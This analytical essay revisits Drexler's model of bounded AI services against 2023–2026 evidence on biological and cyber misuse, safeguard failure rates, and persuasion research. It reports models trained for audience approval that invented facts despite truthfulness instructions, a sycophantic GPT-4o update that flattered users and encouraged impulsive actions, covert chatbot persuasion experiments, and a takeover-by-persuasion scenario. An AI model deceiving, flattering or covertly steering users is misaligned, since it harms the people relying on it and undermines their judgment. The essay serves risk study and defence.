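Drexler reviewed much of his report in 2023, section by section. He said he had imagined specialized systems and had not anticipated anything like language models, though he thought his abstract model still fitted the facts quite well. He now held that general abilities make specialization easier, because developers can adapt one model to many roles with some further training and suitable instructions. His only comment on the section containing the claim about absent abilities was that current uses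 of language models were consistent with it.

That comment is hard to accept. Instructions affect what a model usually does, but the 2019 claim was about what a model *can* do, and that claim had proved wrong. Drexler was more open about the risks elsewhere in the same review, where he wrote that a model able to imitate many kinds of people could readily act out the worst kinds of agent and could also help people who seek power. He also thought language models had made the dangers on his 2019 list more concrete and more urgent.

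He also ranked those dangers for the first time. He expected the main threat to come from people, through malice, the pursuit of power or irresponsibility.

Barnett thought the core of Drexler's model might well be right and only needed an update. He still expected millions of AI systems rather than a single machine that acts as one entity. A critic in the discussion that followed argued that all copies of GPT-4 had the same memories and, apart from the effect of their instructions, the same values. The critic concluded that there were only a handful of AI systems in any sense that mattered, made by three big laboratories, and that the field was moving towards unified agents.

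Barnett agreed that the identical copies counted against Drexler, and that GPT-4 was not very modular. But he still regarded it as a bounded service, because it did not plot with its other copies to reach long-term goals. The critic accepted that there was little agent-like behaviour to judge by yet, and that the trend could change. Three years later, general models are trained for many jobs at once, which supports the critic's view on unity but is much weaker evidence on whether these models have lasting goals of their own.

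Both of them accepted that a few companies train very general models and everybody else builds on them, which matters more for misuse than their dispute does. Barnett thought this concentration might help, because a few developers are easier to control than thousands. That assumes the developers keep their models private, but some publish the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and then anyone with enough hardware can run the model.

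### What a malicious user can ask for

| Service | What limits a malicious user | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow program | It can do only its own task | The task itself may be dangerous |
| General model on its provider's computers | Training to refuse, filters on requests and answers, account bans | The provider has to tell harmful requests from harmless ones |
| General model that anyone can download | Training to refuse, and whatever the developer left out of training | Users can undo these limits, and no provider can monitor them |

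A narrow design keeps irrelevant abilities out of a program, but it doesn't help when the relevant ability is dangerous. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, describes specialized programs that biologists use to predict or design molecules. One survey of the best-performing programs found that 23% had high potential for misuse, and that 61.5% of those were fully open source. A second survey, of 375 biological tools, found that only 3% had any safeguards.

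With a general model, the user's persistence starts to matter. Repeating a request can't make a program do something it isn't able to do, but a filter that stops 99% of harmful requests lets one in a hundred through. If each attempt is independent, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of at least one success. A provider that closes an account after five blocked requests cuts the chance to about 5% per account. The user can open more accounts, but that takes effort and leaves traces. This safeguard doesn't work for downloaded models, which people can run without an account.

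Filters also flag harmless users. Suppose a service has 10 million users who ask about biology, and one in 100,000 of them means harm. A filter that flags 95% of those people and 1% of everyone else will flag 95 dangerous users and about 100,000 harmless ones. Someone then has to decide how to handle a list on which about one user in a thousand is a real threat and many of the others are working scientists.

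### Three sentences on bad actors

Drexler's 2019 list of dangers covers bad actors in three sentences. He wrote that AI services are neutral in themselves and that people can already use them to do deliberate harm. Better services, he wrote, would make such people more powerful, in ways "both expected and as-yet unimagined", but could also help with detection and defence "in compensation".

In his section on optimization, he also wrote that bad actors could misuse even the models of human approval that he wanted developers to build as a safety measure. He didn't elaborate, but a swindler would clearly want to predict what people will approve. He also thought effective countermeasures might need strongly optimized AI.

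He never said whether the compensation would be complete. His example of a food company's system that calls on a neurotoxin service relied on the services being separate. If one general model handles both recipes and toxicology, the company's system calls the same service for both, so the monitor has to read the requests and guess what the person intends.

### Trials in biology

Language models already do very well on written biology tests. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology procedures. In 2025 several developers released models with extra safeguards because they couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

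Researchers run "uplift" studies to find out whether a novice with a model could do anything dangerous, because test scores alone don't show this. The studies compare people who have a model with people who have only the internet. Laws, treaties and the risk of spreading harmful information restrict what researchers can test, so they often use harmless tasks that require similar skills.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026; CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) lists two controlled studies from 2024 that found no significant effect. In 2025 Anthropic reported that its Claude Opus 4 model improved participants' results 2.53-fold, and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 1.70-fold. Bengio and colleagues caution that the earlier null results came from small, possibly unrepresentative groups and quickly went out of date.

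The largest public trial in a real laboratory ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading language models. The researchers had the models' safety filters turned off. Participants worked alone on five tasks that together model the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. They had goals but no instructions, and could try as often as they liked.

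| Outcome | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Finished the three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference was statistically significant. Only nine people finished, so the trial provided little evidence about the main outcome. Its results are compatible with language models cutting the chance of success by three quarters or raising it 2.6-fold. After seeing the data, Hong and colleagues therefore pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that language models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. People with language models were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

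Both groups of participants rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, people with models came to think the models helped them less, while people without models became more convinced that a model would have helped them.

Many readers took the result as evidence for "tacit knowledge", know-how that people acquire only by doing the work. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports a second cause, which the three and another colleague found by going back to the transcripts and laboratory notebooks. One task began with a choice of materials that participants could make entirely at a computer. In the original analysis, 56 people in the group with models had chosen correctly, but only 12 of them (21%) went on to succeed, which suggested that the others lacked manual skill.

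But many of those 56 had ordered both right and wrong materials, then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used materials and a method that could have worked. Twelve of those 29 (41%) succeeded, so practical skill was a smaller obstacle than it had seemed. The models had often given bad advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that mattered. The null result is therefore weaker evidence about current models than about those of mid-2025, though nobody has repeated the trial with 2026 models to see whether novices using them would finish the work.

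Results for work at a computer are very different. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biology tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices who could use several language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those who couldn't (95% range 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four sets with expert scores, novices with models beat the experts, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the comparison may favor the novices. Models alone often scored higher than novices using them, so the novices were not getting the best results the models could give.

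About 90% of participants said they had little trouble getting information that could be used for harm, despite the models' safeguards. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work.

How reassuring that is depends on how much laboratory skill an attacker needs. Jia, Bostock, Mak and their colleagues argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (2026) that the simplest path to misuse takes only basic skills, and that biosecurity experts rely too heavily on attackers' inexperience as a protection. They work at SecureBio, a biosecurity organization whose staff also contributed to the reanalysis and to the study of computer-based tasks, so these three sources are less independent than they look.

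The standard of comparison is also changing. When the developer Reflection tested its Beam model, it compared novices' plans with those of people using Kimi K3, a model that anyone could already download. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the trial as small and without laboratory work, and its results as not statistically significant. This baseline is reasonable for deciding whether one more release adds to the danger. But if every developer compares its model with the last one released, each increase can look small while the total keeps growing. If each new model were 20% more helpful to an attacker than the one before, the help would more than quadruple after eight releases, even though no one had approved an increase of more than 20% at a time.

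### What developers have caught

Besides trials of what people could do with AI, there are developers' threat reports, which describe what some people have tried to do with AI run on the developers' own computers. The evidence of such attempts is strongest for cyberattacks. Bengio and colleagues conclude that criminals and state-backed groups are actively using AI in their operations. In November 2025, one developer reported that an attacker had automated 80–90% of the work of an intrusion, with people stepping in only for critical decisions. As of February 2026, nobody had reported a real-world attack carried out entirely by AI.

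Anthropic has also studied 832 accounts that it banned for malicious cyber activity in the year to March 2026. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), a law firm's summary of the study, reports that 67.3% of the accounts, or about 560, had used AI to write malware. A narrow service for translating documents or answering customers' questions would have been useless for this.

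It is less certain how much extra damage AI has caused. Bengio and colleagues note that ransomware attacks on industrial organizations rose by 87% in a year, but they judge that AI's contribution to these attacks was limited and probably secondary to other causes. They think AI is more likely to have contributed to the rise in phishing, in which criminals trick people into handing over passwords or money.

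Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including cyberattacks, surveillance, fraud, influence campaigns and biological misuse. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) mentions links to China, Russia, Iran and Yemen. According to the broadcaster WDBO, Anthropic said that elaborate cyberattacks no longer require sophisticated skills, and that lone individuals can create threats that were out of reach a year earlier. The company also said that it had picked the most notable and novel cases, so these cases can't show how common such misuse is.

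The biological cases are harder to interpret. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, counts five, all involving scientists whose research could have supported weapons development. In one of them, from May, a filter flagged a request to write a grant application for research on enhancing the chikungunya virus. Engadget's headline, *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research*, is more definite than the case supports. The company stressed that vaccine research can look a lot like work on a weapon, and said it had erred on the side of caution.

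These cases give some support to Drexler's hope for detection. AI found suspicious requests among a vast number of ordinary ones, and the provider could refuse to help. But the cases also show that detecting a suspicious request is far from establishing what somebody intends. A provider's records also don't cover people who run a downloaded model on their own machines.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro: leaving the dangerous material out

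A developer has to set limits on a downloadable model before releasing it. The Chinese company Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced in October 2026 and released for download in early November. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) connects the decision to fears that more autonomous AI could greatly increase hacking. Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that the company removed material on cyberattacks from the model's training and measured the effect.

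| Model | Score on a hacking test |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro before the reduction | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |

This was a deliberate attempt to keep a model from gaining an ability, but the model gained most of it anyway. The new training would have added 57.5 points to the predecessor's score. Leaving out the cyberattack material reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. The other 48 points presumably came from general improvement at programming and long tasks, which is what customers were paying for.

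The reduction looks larger when measured by failures, because the share of tasks the model failed doubled from 9.5% to 19%. That could matter in a long attack in which every step has to work. With ten independent steps at those success rates, the chance of completing all ten falls from 37% to 12%. But attackers can usually retry a failed step, and with two tries at each step the chance falls from 91% to 69%.

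The timing of Moonshot's intervention may partly explain this. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the new model uses the same base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its later training, which covered hundreds of kinds of task together. Anything the base had learned about hacking would still be there.

Drexler's argument about information suggests that leaving material out of training data may work better in biology than in computer security. He allowed that a system can infer some of what its developers leave out. Breaking into software depends largely on understanding software, so a very good programmer can work out much of it without reading a hacking manual. Specific facts about a pathogen are harder to infer, because reasoning alone can't supply the result of an experiment. Developers have begun to exclude data on pathogens, but Bengio and colleagues warn that many such safeguards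 have had little thorough testing and that users can remove them from open-weight models.

Moonshot's decision still had some value. It made the released model worse at hacking than it would have been, which may have put the company at a disadvantage, since it competes on ability. It also provided a numerical measure of how much protection this kind of restraint gave. But the same release gave anyone who could run it a model far better at hacking than Kimi K3.

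### Which misuse could become a catastrophe?

Cyber misuse is by far the better documented danger. Developers mostly describe cases of intrusion, theft, fraud and spying, which can ruin people and companies but don't threaten civilization. Victims can often disconnect their machines, restore their data and patch their software, although AI now finds flaws faster than many organizations can fix them. A long attack on electricity or water supplies could kill many people. The evidence so far suggests that such an attack has become easier to attempt, but it doesn't show that lone attackers could sustain one while governments and companies worked to restore supply.

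In biology the evidence is thinner and the possible harm is much greater. A contagious disease keeps spreading without the attacker's help, so a single successful attack could be catastrophic. None of the trials tested a complete attack, and none of Anthropic's five cases involved one. The trials provide estimates of how much AI improves performance on parts of the work, but nobody has the numbers needed to calculate the risk from those estimates.

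The risk depends heavily on how many people try to start a pandemic and how likely each is to succeed. As an invented example, suppose 1,000 people in the world would try, each with a 1-in-100,000 chance of succeeding in a given year. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 1% a year. If AI makes each attempt 1.4 times as likely to work, the estimate from the laboratory trial, that chance rises to 1.4%. If AI makes each attempt four times as likely to work, it rises to about 4%. If AI also persuades more people that they could succeed, so that ten times as many try, it rises to about 33%. If each person's original chance were a thousand times smaller, that 33% would be only about 0.04%.

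The trials may also have tested the wrong people, since they mostly tested novices, whereas Anthropic's five cases all involved scientists. Bengio and colleagues describe a continuing debate about whether AI mainly makes beginners dangerous or makes experts more efficient. A trained biologist already has the practical skill that many novices lacked in the 2025 trials, and could benefit most from the analysis that models do best. But trained biologists are far fewer than novices, and many work in institutions where colleagues might notice something odd.

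People can also combine services that are individually harmless into something harmful, and safeguards that judge each request separately may miss it.

For these reasons the evidence supports treating biological misuse as a plausible route to catastrophe, but it can't show how likely that route is. A person supplies the goal, so the AI doesn't need goals of its own. It only has to be good at bounded tasks, many of which a medical researcher would also want done.

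Some of the best defences work outside the model. Bengio and colleagues list checks on orders for synthetic DNA, better surveillance of infectious disease, cleaner indoor air and drugs that act against many viruses. A DNA supplier can check an order without knowing which model the customer used, if any. But these checks give little protection if the customer can go to a careless supplier. Gounder finds gaps in the rules on both DNA screening and risky research, and Anthropic stopped its five cases voluntarily.

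## From 2023: services that succeed by pleasing or manipulating people

People who misuse an AI service usually harm somebody else, but a service can also harm its own users, who may like it so much that they keep coming back. A developer can cause this without intending to, by rewarding the system for being popular or for getting people to take its advice.

### Two ways to score an adviser

Drexler discusses this problem in his report's section on "oracles", Bostrom's term for AI systems that answer questions instead of acting in the world. He points out that an oracle still affects the world through the people who follow its advice. Its safety depends partly on how developers score that advice.

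Suppose they score it on results. Let *p* be the probability that a client follows the advice and *V* the value of what happens if so, and count the outcome as zero if the client ignores it. The expected score is

*S*(results) = *p* × *V*

The system can raise this score by giving better advice, but also by making the client more likely to follow it. Developers can instead score only what happens when the client does follow the advice:

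*S*(results given acceptance) = E[outcome | client follows the advice] = *V*

The second measure omits *p*, the probability that the client follows the advice. Suppose the advice is worth 100 and a client would follow it half the time. By hiding a risk or inventing a deadline, the system could raise that to 90%. Its score on the first measure would rise from 50 to 90, but its score on the second would stay at 100, so it would gain nothing from the manipulation.

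The choice of measure also affects which advice the system gives. In this invented example, the last column scores popularity alone:

| Advice | Value if the client follows it | Chance of acceptance | Results | Results given acceptance | Popularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound but demanding | 100 | 50% | 50 | **100** | 50 |
| Weaker but easier to sell | 70 | 90% | **63** | 70 | 90 |
| Pleasant but harmful | −20 | 95% | −19 | −20 | **95** |

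Drexler thought that an oracle scored on results would at least distort its account of drawbacks and risks, and that the usual problems of AI agents would return "with full force". He preferred oracles that offer several options with different benefits and drawbacks and let the client choose. He added that this removes only the motive to manipulate, and an honestly presented plan can still be terrible.

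His remedy is also harder to apply than it looks from the formula, because clients differ. Suppose the advice is worth 150 to half of them and 50 to the rest. If everyone follows it, the average is 100. If the system words it so that only the first half accept, the average among those who follow it rises to 150. A developer who scores the system only on clients who accepted therefore gives it a new incentive to influence who accepts. To avoid this, the developer has to estimate what the advice would be worth to every client, including those who turned it down.

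### The exception for competition

Drexler ends the section with an exception that makes it much less reassuring. If developers compete and measure success by demand, he writes, the incentives are "perverse", and the most popular systems may be built to seduce people. He compares these systems to news that spreads whether or not it is true, and to food that stimulates the appetite whether or not it is healthy.

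Scoring a system on popularity, as in the last column of the table, is worse than scoring it on results, because a manipulative adviser no longer loses points when its advice does harm.

His example from 2018 was XiaoIce, a chatbot whose training objectives included forming supportive emotional relationships with people and keeping conversations going as long as possible. He wrote that it did this very well. XiaoIce fits the definition of a service, since each conversation ends and uses few resources. These limits on time and resources don't help much, because the harm builds up in the user's habits rather than through any plan the system has.

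### Training models to win customers, votes and attention

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested what happens when developers train language models to win over an audience. Two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches for Amazon products, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news articles. Another language model played an audience of 20 people with different personalities, who chose between two versions of each message and explained their choices. El and Zou trained the two models on the winning versions and, in one variant, also trained them to predict the audience's comments. GPT-4o then checked the messages for misleading or harmful content.

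These are the results for the variant with comments:

| Task and model | Win rate against the untrained model | Misleading messages before training | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

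Two trained models added or changed details despite instructions to stay truthful. One advertised a watch case as silicone, although the product description never mentioned the material, and the other changed a bombing's death toll from 78 to 80.

The direction of the effect is fairly consistent, but its size is easy to exaggerate. The abstract reports 188.6% more disinformation on social media, which is a rise from 1.7% to 4.8% for Qwen. Llama became more popular on the same task while spreading less disinformation. For sales, the abstract pairs the gain from one training method with the increase in deception from the other, so the two figures don't show how much deception accompanies a given gain.

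El and Zou also checked one result with real people, who preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons, so the simulated audience was a reasonable guide to what appeals to people. But nobody in either audience bought the watch case and found out what it was made of. In a real market, sellers would face returns and bad reviews for some of these lies. A false death toll would have fewer consequences because hardly any reader will check it.

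### The flattering version of GPT-4o

OpenAI ran into the same problem with ChatGPT. In April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind the chatbot, that flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

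The update did well in most tests before release, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, so it had only these vague concerns to weigh against the good results, and it decided to release the update. It finished the release on 25 April and began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

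This is close to what Drexler described, because the company trusted a measure of appeal over people who suspected that something was wrong. The episode lasted less than a week, which is evidence that companies can correct such mistakes. But the flattery was blatant, and an update that made the model only a little too agreeable might have stayed in place.

OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy and to let problems of this kind block a release. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it also promised to give more weight to long-term user satisfaction. That should help with advice people come to regret, but it won't help with a comfortable false belief that they never have reason to question.

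The risk is greatest for people who treat a chatbot as a companion or counsellor. OpenAI said that far more people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than a year earlier. Georgetown Law published its *Tech Brief* on the subject in response to a *New York Times* article about users whom a chatbot's answers "sent spiraling". Such harm can be terrible for the people involved and their families, but a service could threaten a civilization only if it damaged the judgment of a great many people on questions they decide together.

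### What AI can do in one conversation

A flattering chatbot mostly confirms what people already think, but AI can also change their minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading models with human persuaders in four experiments involving 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation. The shifts below are relative to a conversation about a neutral topic.

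| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Top performers in a tournament of 1,154 laypeople | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The researchers tried to give the debaters every advantage. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. During coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place.

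The AI's advantage seems to come from writing more, and faster. It averaged 294 words per reply and answered almost at once, while the debaters averaged 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters.

The number of factual claims in a conversation strongly predicted how much people changed their views. The number of accurate claims predicted this less strongly, and people mostly could not tell which claims were false. This matters for Drexler's exception because competition can discourage deception only if customers eventually notice it.

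In the fourth experiment, people could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with AI increased the average gift by 21 pence compared with a neutral chat. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased it by about 7 pence.

When Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with participants five to ten months later, AI's effect on attitudes had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

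### What happens in ordinary use

Everyone in those experiments had agreed to sit through the conversation. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested something closer to the feared scenario of a company quietly steering its users. They built their own chatbot and gave 3,160 American voters four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, they instructed one group's chatbot to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally. Another group used a normal chatbot and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation.

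| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitudes, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift in support for $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

The one-point shift was too small to distinguish from zero, though the shift on the broader attitude scale was just about detectable.

Covert persuasion has to reach people and then convince them, and the chatbot was poor at both. It raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never saw it mentioned, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create openings. The overall effect is roughly the share of people reached multiplied by the effect on each of them:

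0.51 × 0.068 ≈ 0.035

Reaching everybody would therefore have given an effect of about 0.07, still only a fifth of the open conversation's, because a passing remark about basic income in a chat about household bills is not very persuasive.

Users also rated the chatbot as more biased than the control group did, and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Velez and colleagues conclude that a company could persuade more people by arguing harder or more often, but that doing so would make it easier to catch.

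The researchers acknowledge the study's limits. They chose a subject on which few people have firm views, which should have made persuasion easier. But participants knew they were in a study, and the researchers only changed the chatbot's instructions, whereas a determined company could train the model itself to persuade.

Real campaigns have had similar trouble getting attention. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for signs of AI persuasion in the 2026 US midterm elections and found none. In one campaign, 1.7% of the voters who received texts from a chatbot replied, and at most a fifth of those, or about three in every thousand recipients, kept going for an hour or more. Tadepalli also notes that Republicans paid for around 90% of the AI-generated advertising and lost badly, but this is weaker evidence because many factors affect an election result and advertisements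 don't hold conversations with voters.

Language models also lower the cost of persuasion only moderately. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, cites an estimate of $48 to $75 per persuaded voter for language models, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for ordinary campaigning. That saving is useful, but it would not let a campaign buy whatever result it wanted.

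### Could this become a catastrophe?

Some writers on AI risk have long thought persuasion might be enough. LessWrong's *AI Persuasion*, an index of posts on the subject, lists one by Daniel Kokotajlo whose title asks about "AI takeover without AGI or agency". Without an AI that wants to take over, the most plausible path runs through a failure of collective judgment:

1. Developers compete for users, and the services that please or mislead people gain ground.
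2. People rely on them for news, advice and company, and use them to check what they hear elsewhere.
3. Many people come to share the same false beliefs, because a few models serve most of them. Or each person gets a different comfortable story, and they can't agree on the facts.
4. A danger appears that calls for a joint decision, such as a pandemic, a looming war or an AI system that people are losing control of.
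5. Voters and officials deny the danger or argue about it until they can no longer stop it.

Every system on this path could be a bounded service. Competition to hand decisions to machines would make things worse, but it isn't necessary, since people could keep all their formal authority and use it badly. The path requires the fourth step, because mass deception would be catastrophic mainly by stopping people from dealing with some other problem.

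One objection is that people and institutions adapt. OpenAI withdrew its update within days, and voters ignored the campaign chatbots. Velez and colleagues add that a chatbot can't persuade people without showing them its arguments, so outside auditors could send it the same questions every week and look for changes in its answers.

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued for or against it. The models could substantially raise or lower belief in the theory, but a later correction reversed the increases.

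The same experiments also show where adaptation could fail. People rated the model that promoted the conspiracy as more informative and collaborative than the one that debunked it, and they trusted AI more afterwards. Customers who feel that way won't switch to an honest competitor or ask for a correction. Warning labels may not help either, since Hackenburg and colleagues note that labelling messages as AI-generated has not been found to make them less persuasive.

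Suppose 55% of voters recognize a danger and a simple majority is enough to act on it. A covert effect of one point, the size that Velez and colleagues measured, would leave 54%, which is still a majority. An effect that small could matter only in a vote already within about a point of even. A 21-point drop would leave 34% and block the response, but nearly every voter would need to have an openly persuasive conversation shortly before the vote, with nobody arguing the other side.

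So the measured effects justify worrying about close elections much more than about the end of civilization. The experiments did not test the slower danger that Drexler had in mind with XiaoIce, because eight weeks of remarks about one policy is a poor model of how ten years with an adviser that nearly always agrees would affect a person's judgment.

Another gap is who controls the advisers. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that the companies supplying the most persuasive models could gain influence by choosing which positions those models will argue for, even if everyone has equal access to the models. Drexler expected that effective countermeasures would need AI-enabled communication that influences large audiences, but whoever ran such a system could also use it to mislead them.

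Instructing models to be accurate might make that safer. When Costello and colleagues told a model to give only accurate information, it became far less effective at promoting conspiracy theories. But El and Zou also told their models to be truthful, and most still became less truthful once training rewarded them for winning people over.
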